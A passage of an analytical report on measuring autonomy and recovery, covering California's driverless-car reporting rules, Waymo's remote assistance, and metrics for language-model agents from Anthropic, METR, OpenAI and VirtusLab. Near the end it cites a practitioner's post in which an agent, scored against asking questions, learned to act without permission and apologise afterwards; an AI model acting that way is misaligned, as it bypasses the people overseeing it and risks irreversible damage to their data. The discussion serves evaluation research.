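| Heavy rain makes the car pull over, and the rain soon passes | Recoverable alone | Recoverable alone |
| The car stops at a confusing road closure, and a remote worker confirms a way round | Recoverable alone | Recoverable with people |
| A tire bursts, and the car pulls over | Recoverable alone | Recoverable with people |

Safety recovery can fail too. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes one case. In October 2021, the system in a Pony.ai test car shut down, apparently because it mistook a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

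Even a successful stop may be safe only for the people in the car. In 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority complained of driverless cars that blocked traffic lanes for minutes to hours. During a power cut in December 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped on the city's roads because the traffic signals were out. They eventually completed their trips. On 4 July 2026, traffic jams drained the batteries of many driverless cars, which made the jams worse (Guillaud, 2026, *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*). A remote worker's advice cannot move a car with a flat battery. If the goal includes letting a fire engine through, a car that has stopped in the wrong place has not yet recovered.

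### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies to report each year how often their test cars "disengaged". The California State Assembly paper gives the old legal definition, which covered any deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars without a driver, it covered deactivations that safety required. Companies also reported the miles driven and the circumstances of each disengagement.

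It is tempting to divide the miles by the disengagements and rank the companies. But in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the department warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The main difficulty is that the number of takeovers depends on the supervisor as well as the car:

takeovers per mile = d × c

Here d is the number of doubtful situations per mile, and c is the share of them in which the test driver steps in. Suppose two companies use identical cars on identical roads, and each meets 100 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles. Five of each company's situations would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 80 times, preventing all five crashes. The other company's drivers wait longer, take over 20 times and prevent four.

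The first company reports a disengagement every 1,250 miles, and the second reports one every 5,000 miles. The second looks four times better, although both use the same software and the second had a crash. A company could improve its figure by asking its drivers to be less careful. The robot arm that moved a cube into a tray also called for help more often under a more cautious rule. Researchers who count human interventions in the runs of language-model agents face the same problem.

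A mile through a city center also usually contains more doubtful situations than a mile through a quiet suburb. The reports covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, but they left out tests in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to carry paying passengers. Waymo, which had such a permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the Assembly paper. The reports therefore gave the public little information about takeovers in the cars that carried the most customers.

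### The rules since April 2026

California's DMV abolished disengagement reports in rules announced on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that many disengagements were precautionary or routine and gave little insight into safety. The companies had made the same argument and had an interest in ending an unflattering statistic, but the argument is still a good one, for the reasons above.

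Monthly reports replace the annual ones starting 120 days after the rules take effect, which means late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of the announcement.

- **With a test driver:** companies report each time the driver took over because of a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably.
- **Without a driver:** companies report each "vehicle immobilization", a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely.

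Companies must also report their mileage and, during testing, hard braking. According to the Assembly paper, the reports on malfunctions, immobilizations and mileage cover deployed cars as well as test cars, which closes the largest gap in the old system.

The malfunction count still involves judgment, because the company decides whether a malfunction prompted the takeover. If a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company might attribute the braking to a malfunction or to simple caution. But the rules require a company to report a malfunction even if its simulations suggest that no crash would have followed.

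An immobilization is less open to interpretation, since it depends on whether someone had to move the car. The number of reported immobilizations comes close to an official count of states that are recoverable only with human help. The reports must include how many minutes the car was stopped, what the company tried first, who finally moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks.

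Oddly, a car that gets moving again after a remote worker's advice does not seem to count as immobilized under this definition, because nobody retrieved or drove it. The report's list of possible outcomes nevertheless includes a car "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". Suppose two companies' cars get stuck equally often, but one company's staff send advice and the other's steer the cars remotely. The second company would report more immobilizations, even though both depended on people equally often.

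### What Waymo's remote staff do

California distinguishes between remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal so that it can continue a trip when it "encounters a situation it cannot manage". The assistant can also tell the car to fall back to a minimal risk condition, but the car does the driving. Remote drivers need a state permit. The department first proposed requiring permits for assistants too, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants are responsible for neither the driving nor the fallback.

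Waymo says it uses only assistants. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that staff do not watch the cars continuously. They answer specific questions from a car, which can use or reject the advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the staff work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a team in the United States can move a stopped car. The team does this by sending a prompt to move at 2 miles an hour, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026).

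As of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for Waymo's fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. It may have grown since. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities, a number that was still rising.

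Waymo has not said how often its cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which allows at most about 106 seconds of staff time for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. Waymo's staff therefore cannot be secretly driving the cars or watching each one closely. They could still be answering frequent requests for help. If an answer takes ten seconds, they could give about ten per ride.

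### Is a car that asks for help autonomous?

Under California's rules, a car that sometimes requests guidance can still be autonomous, because the definition requires only that it can drive in its permitted conditions without a person physically controlling it or monitoring how it drives. To get a permit for driverless testing, a company must certify that its cars are at level 4 or 5 and that they have a communication link for remote support where applicable. The regulator evidently considers these requirements compatible. Human drivers, too, are still driving when they ask for directions or wait for a police officer to wave them on.

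Markey's office argues that cars which often need remote guidance "still rely heavily on human intervention", whoever is steering, and that this undermines the companies' claims. It also doubts that the cars will reliably reject bad advice, as every company promised. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car, which had the final decision, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

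The two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of recovery. The companies' claim is about safety recovery, and the design supports it, because several companies' cars go to a minimal risk condition by themselves if the connection to remote staff fails. Markey's office fairly replies that this assumes the car can get off the road without advice, and the school bus case shows that advice can affect safety even when the connection works. For task recovery, the cars do depend on people to some extent, and only the companies know how much. It seems accurate to call such a car autonomous in driving and partly dependent in finishing its trips. If the companies published how often their cars request help, outsiders could judge the extent of that dependence.

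Tesla's position is harder to defend, because its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. The company describes this as a last resort that avoids waiting for someone to come and recover the car. While remote staff are in control, a person is driving the car, even if it drove itself for the rest of the day.

### Why a fixed role is easier to compare

Automation levels avoid the problem of the cautious test driver because they describe roles. J3016, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, bases the levels on what the design expects each party to do, "not necessarily" on what they actually do. A driver who neglects to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Similarly, a level 3 car stays at level 3, rather than becoming level 4, even if its user never needs to take over.

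The level also stays the same when a fleet drives on different roads. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a string of incidents, and that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. A fleet that drives mostly on local streets will probably send help requests at a different rate per mile, even with the same software. Anyone comparing the rates before and after the suspension could mistake the effect of the new mix of roads for a change in how well the cars drive.

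The drawback of this stability is that a level contains little information about quality. One level 4 car might get stuck every ten miles and another every 10,000. The level is also partly the company's own claim, since the company certifies it when applying for a permit.

A count of human interventions is more useful when it specifies what the helper did. "Someone had to come and drive the car away" describes roughly the same event at every company, whereas "a test driver took over" can mean anything from a narrowly avoided crash to a driver getting nervous. Even then, a report should also give the miles driven and the type of road, and separately count the times when a remote worker's advice was enough.

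## Measuring the autonomy of language-model agents when help is available

A driverless car's automation level describes its design, so it doesn't change with how often the user takes over. Most figures on the autonomy of language-model agents, however, come from records of what agents and their users did. These figures depend on who was available to help, but often don't include that information.

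### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of records. Complete Claude Code sessions show when a person stepped in. A sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) shows what customers' own agents do with Anthropic's models. Anthropic has no reliable way to link these calls into sessions, so it judges each one separately.

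| Measure | Result | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 | Claude Code |
| Human interventions per session | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December | Claude Code, Anthropic's own staff |
| Tool calls with a person apparently involved | 73% | Customers' agents |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% | Customers' agents |

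A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Only one turn in 1,000 is as long as those in the first row, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model may do the same work faster. Turn length also doesn't show how well the work went, since a turn can be long because the agent repaired its own mistake after half an hour or because it spent 45 minutes building on one.

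Interventions per session fell by 39 percent. As with takeovers by test drivers, this could mean either fewer doubtful situations or staff watching less closely. The success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the first explanation. But the doubling applies only to those tasks, and Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded.

Users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced do so in over 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupt about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Experienced users would therefore seem to supervise less to someone who counted only approvals, and more to someone who counted only interruptions.

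Many interventions do not fix a problem. Anthropic grouped 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7 percent the user had already received enough help, in another 7 percent the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5 percent the user had changed the requirements. These last three groups provide little evidence about whether the agent could have continued alone.

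Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops). In 12 percent of its stops, it asks for missing credentials or access. These requests can make an otherwise dead-end state recoverable with human help, but a simple count of stops gives them the same weight as questions about preferences.

The 73 percent figure is rough too. Claude made these classifications, and when Anthropic's researchers checked them by hand, those that found no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer may review an agent's work later, outside the records that Anthropic can see. A person who takes part in a conversation also may not be able to repair what the agent breaks.

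### What "irreversible" can mean for one action

Anthropic's main text gives one example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, and leaves the exact definitions to an appendix. In the sample, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 calls.

An irreversible action need not be an error. Most emails to customers, for example, are presumably ones that somebody wanted to send. Many serious errors begin with an action that looks easy to undo, such as overwriting an uncommitted file. The share of actions that lead to a dead end could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8 percent.

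The classifier has access to the call and the conversation around it, but not to the customer's backups. The PocketOS deletion would have looked irreversible to it, although Railway had another copy. A deletion at a company whose backups have silently failed could look reversible. The label for a destructive action is therefore a guess about recovery arrangements that may be hidden from both the agent and the classifier.

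Judging each action separately creates a further problem, because two reversible actions can add up to an irreversible loss. Suppose one helper agent deletes a folder and another clears out old backups, including the folder's, to save space. Either action alone is harmless because the other copy remains, so a classifier that looks at each call separately can reasonably label both reversible, even though together they destroy the data.

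The share of irreversible actions also depends on whether it is measured per action or per task. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. If an agent reads and edits files 499 times and then sends one wrong invoice, only 0.2 percent of its actions are irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly at 0.8 percent, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.992^100) of taking at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, since an agent that answers customers sends far more email than one that fixes code. The true share of tasks with an irreversible action could therefore be much lower, but Anthropic's data can't be used to determine it without a way to link calls from the same task.

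A more useful label would describe the repair. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026), a post by a practitioner, argues that sorting actions into reversible and irreversible is too coarse because reversals differ in expense and completeness. The software vendor TinyFish adds that reversibility "has to be staffed", meaning that an undo that exists in principle may be useless in practice. For the deleted folder, the label might read "restorable from last night's backup by an administrator, with the loss of today's work", which requires information beyond the tool call.

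### Tests that allow no human help

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the question of who helped by letting nobody help. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent works on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. Each task gets six independent runs. METR also estimates how long a human expert would take, usually by paying experts to do the task. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

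P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the "50 percent time horizon", the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If β were 1, the agent would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of length h/4.

The horizon measures task difficulty. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic's 45 minutes is elapsed time in ordinary use, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

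In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November with new and longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

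Statistical re-analyses mainly change the size of the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried, but that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

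METR tests agents without human help, so a supervisor cannot lower an agent's score through nervousness or raise it through expertise. In this report's terms, METR counts a state as recoverable if the agent can repair it alone or with the tools in its test environment. If that environment includes Git, a revert counts as the agent's own work.

The drawback is that a failure a colleague would have prevented with one sentence counts the same as one in which the agent destroyed the data. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If an agent fails a task in six attempts out of six, the task may have been far beyond it, or it may have lacked one piece of information that it would have known to ask for.

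### Measures of real work

OpenAI has begun to estimate how agents do on tasks that its researchers actually assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated human time for the task | Completed without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
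|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

These rates are much lower than METR's horizon of a working week would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent success, horizons inferred from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of the gap is probably because real tasks are messier and harder to check, but the definition of success may also contribute. Agents did not complete 54 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks "without human intervention",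 but they may have finished some of these after a short correction, and the researchers who assigned them might well regard those as successes.

Other measures track how much work people delegate to agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This shows what users are willing to request, but not what they get.

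Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions.

The same study has unusually direct evidence on how agents recover when working with people. Anthropic selected sessions with problems, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, and compared them by how well the user seemed to understand the task. It counted a session as a "verified success" if a classifier judged it successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

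| Sessions that hit trouble | Novice users | Expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |
| Ended in at least partial success | 60% | About 80% |
| Abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month, but it is still a correlation. Claude also inferred each user's expertise from the same transcript that showed whether the session succeeded, so success may have made users look more expert. Even so, whether a state is "recoverable with people" probably depends a good deal on who those people are. If a company replaced its experienced engineers with novices, its agents could recover less often even if the agents themselves didn't change.

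### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes autonomy through roles, as the car industry does. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that processes calculations unattended has high autonomy. The last column of this table shows what each role implies the user can do about an error.

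| Level | User's role | What the user can do about an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Correct it directly, since the user plans and runs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the agent's output or take over its part |
| 3 | Consultant | Pause the agent, ask for changes and have it repeat steps |
| 4 | Approver | Refuse a proposed action before it takes effect |
| 5 | Observer | Notice the error while watching the agent work |

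Moving from level 2 to level 3 changes which states are recoverable. At level 3, the user may be unable to take control from the agent or freely edit its work, and then has to repair errors by telling the agent what to do. This works if the agent merely misunderstood the request, but if the agent cannot carry out the repair, the user can recover only by reaching the files another way.

The levels describe how a user is allowed to help, so an agent can stay at level 4 for years without its approver refusing anything. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* therefore proposes certificates of an agent's level, together with evaluations in which a user works with the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* does something similar with less effort, scoring the code that runs an agent for possible impact and built-in oversight without running the agent. Inspecting the code could show whether an agent may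 call a restore command, but not whether last night's backup is readable.

### One hundred runs, counted three ways

Suppose an agent does the same kind of task 100 times. In 60 runs it makes no error. In 15 it makes an error and repairs it with ordinary actions, in 10 it repairs an error by calling a revert, in 10 a person repairs the damage, and in 5 the error is never repaired. The other 95 runs all succeed.

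| Repairs that count | Successful runs | Recovery after an error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's ordinary actions | 75 of 100 (75%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Those and the revert | 85 of 100 (85%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Those and a person's help | 95 of 100 (95%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |

All six percentages describe the same runs. A company that sells the agent could advertise 95 percent, and a critic could reply that it recovers from barely a third of its errors, with both figures calculated correctly.

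Recovery rates need careful interpretation because they can fall when an agent improves. Suppose the developer stops the agent from making the 15 easy errors it used to repair alone. The agent now makes no errors in 75 runs, and in the other 25 it makes errors that it fails to repair with ordinary actions. Its recovery rate on the strictest count drops from 37.5 percent to zero, although its success rate stays at 75 percent and users wait through fewer mistakes. Duan and Zhao and their colleagues, who labelled failed runs, found large differences in how agents deal with errors, but such differences mean little unless we also know how many errors each agent made and how difficult they were to repair.

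The success rate may also overstate what the agent did alone, because a person may have prevented an error by answering a question in some of the 60 runs without errors. Those runs appear as the agent's unaided work on every line of the table.

### Help that the agent did not need

It is tempting to read 85 percent as the success rate the agent would have if everyone went home. The log does not support this, because people sometimes step in just before the agent would have repaired the error itself. If a share u of the ten human repairs were unnecessary in this sense, the success rate without people would be:

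85 + 10u percent

This is somewhere between 85 and 95. The revert makes the 75 percent uncertain in the same way. An agent with a quick undo will use it for errors it could have fixed by hand, so removing the undo may lose fewer than ten runs.

An evaluator can estimate u by withholding help at random. In a test environment where nothing of value can break, a program could block half of people's attempts to step in and let the agent continue. If the agent recovered in 3 out of 10 blocked cases, u would be about 0.3 and the success rate without people about 88 percent, though ten cases would give only a rough estimate. Withholding help on a live system would usually be irresponsible, which is one reason usage records cannot replace tests.

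Removing human help can also reduce errors. Some agents may work less carefully when they can rely on a supervisor to catch mistakes, and some users write vaguer instructions when they expect to be there to clarify them. The formula and all the figures in the example assume that the agent behaves the same way with or without a helper.

The five failures are not proof of dead ends either, since better tools or more attentive staff might have repaired some of them.

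### How the score changes the agent

Developers choose and train agents partly by their scores, so a rule about help can change how agents behave. VirtusLab, a consultancy, defines an *Agent Autonomy Score* in its guide for software teams as the share of tasks that an agent takes from assignment to merge (when its code joins the main project) with "no clarifying questions, no course corrections, no manual fixes". A task on which the agent asks a clarifying question therefore counts the same as a task it fails.

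Three hypothetical agents each attempt the same 100 tasks, 20 of which contain a point where the right action is unclear. The cautious agent asks a person at each of these points. The bold agent never asks and guesses right at 12 of the 20. The dependent agent asks for help on every task.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a request for help | Score if any request counts as failure | Score if requests are ignored |
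|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Bold | 92 | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| Dependent | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If requests for help count as failures, the bold agent scores highest, even though it leaves eight tasks broken. If the score ignores requests, the cautious and dependent agents tie, and the dependent one gets full credit for work that other people may have done.

A price on each request is better than either extreme. Give the agent 1 point for success and charge it c points for asking. Suppose that asking always leads to success, while pressing on succeeds with probability p and otherwise does H points' worth of damage. The agent then gets a higher expected score by asking whenever:

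c < (1 − p)(1 + H)

With p = 0.9 and no damage from failure, a question is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.1 points. If a wrong guess deletes a customer's records and H is 9, a question is worthwhile at any penalty up to a full point. The right penalty therefore depends on what would go wrong if the agent didn't ask. A fixed penalty per question, like D in planning theory, would be too high for some questions and too low for others.

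*When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026) describes an evaluation that scored action positively and treated the question "should I proceed?" as friction. The agent learned to act first and apologise afterwards. This is one practitioner's post, not an experiment, but it matches what the inequality predicts when c is high and the score leaves out H.

Asking for help too often also does harm. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes that an agent which stops at every question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, and that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. A request that the user approves without reading takes time and fixes no errors. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. This looks sensible, though Anthropic cautions that Claude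 may not be stopping at the right moments. Under VirtusLab's score, the extra check-ins would only lower Claude's result.

VirtusLab's guide partly remedies this. At the level where it recommends the score, it also requires teams to record each run's outcome as success, flawed, blocked or manual, and to respond differently to each kind of failure. With those records, a team could tell the bold agent from the cautious one, which it could not do from the single percentage alone.

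### What a report could contain

A fuller report would count each grade of help separately and state the conditions of the runs. For the 100 invented runs, the conditions might be that the agent could call Git, that the project had a nightly backup only an administrator could restore, and that one engineer watched every run and answered requests within ten minutes. The results might then look like this.

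| Outcome | Runs | Who noticed the error | Average cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 60 | | |
| Repaired by the agent alone | 15 | The agent, 15 | 4 minutes of agent time |
| Repaired by a revert the agent called | 10 | The agent, 7; an automatic test, 3 | 20 minutes of lost agent work |
| Repaired by a person | 10 | The agent, 4; the engineer, 6 | 12 minutes of the engineer's time |
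| Never repaired | 5 | The customer, 5 | The task, and any damage |

The column on who noticed each error helps readers estimate how the agent would do under other arrangements. Suppose another company has an engineer on call but nobody watching. That engineer would still learn of the four errors that the agent reported, but not the six that were spotted by the engineer in this test. If the agent behaves the same way there and cannot repair those six itself, it will succeed in 89 runs out of 100. A company without automatic tests could similarly subtract the three reverts that a test prompted.

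The report should also include the time spent watching for problems. The ten human repairs took only two hours in total. But if the engineer spent five minutes watching each run, that came to 500 minutes to rescue six runs, or about 83 minutes per rescue, not counting repairs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the task. For a routine code change, the company would do better to let the run fail and start again, but for a payment it might want a second engineer watching too.

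The report should count questions answered before any error separately from repairs, because they would otherwise go uncounted in the 60 clean runs. Robot-learning researchers already measure how fast performance improves per intervention, but they have the same difficulty with labels that people supply during a reset.

### Objections

The five-row table and its conditions are more useful than a single number for deciding whether to run an agent on live data. Most readers want one number, though, and that is reasonable for a press release. Anyone who needs a single figure can use the row that matches their situation, such as 75 percent for an agent without tools or people, but they should choose the row before they see the results.

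A more serious difficulty is that some entries require judgment. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a detour was an error, or whether the agent or the engineer noticed it first, and Anthropic's experience shows that a model can report human involvement where there was none. Software can log the other entries, which are restore commands, requests and messages from users. For those that need judgment, two reviewers could label the same sample and publish how often they agreed. They would still miss some help, such as a colleague replacing a missing file without mentioning it.

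Companies could also game the categories by listing human repairs in the row for tools, for example when a "tool" sends the agent's problem to a person in a call centre. The report can prevent this by classifying each repair by who carried it out, regardless of what the agent called. Companies could still decline to publish the table. The driverless-car companies that declined to tell a senator how often their cars ask for help could have produced one, but presumably saw no advantage in doing so.

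Results from one workplace often won't carry over to another, because the backups and staff will differ. For comparing models, a test like METR's, with identical conditions and no people, is better. But such a test leaves out a skill that matters in most workplaces: recognising a problem early and taking it to the right person with enough information to fix it. Evaluators could test that skill under fixed conditions by giving every agent the same scripted helper, which has certain information and permissions and answers after a set delay. A scripted helper is a poor imitation of a colleague, but its limitations would be the same for every agent.
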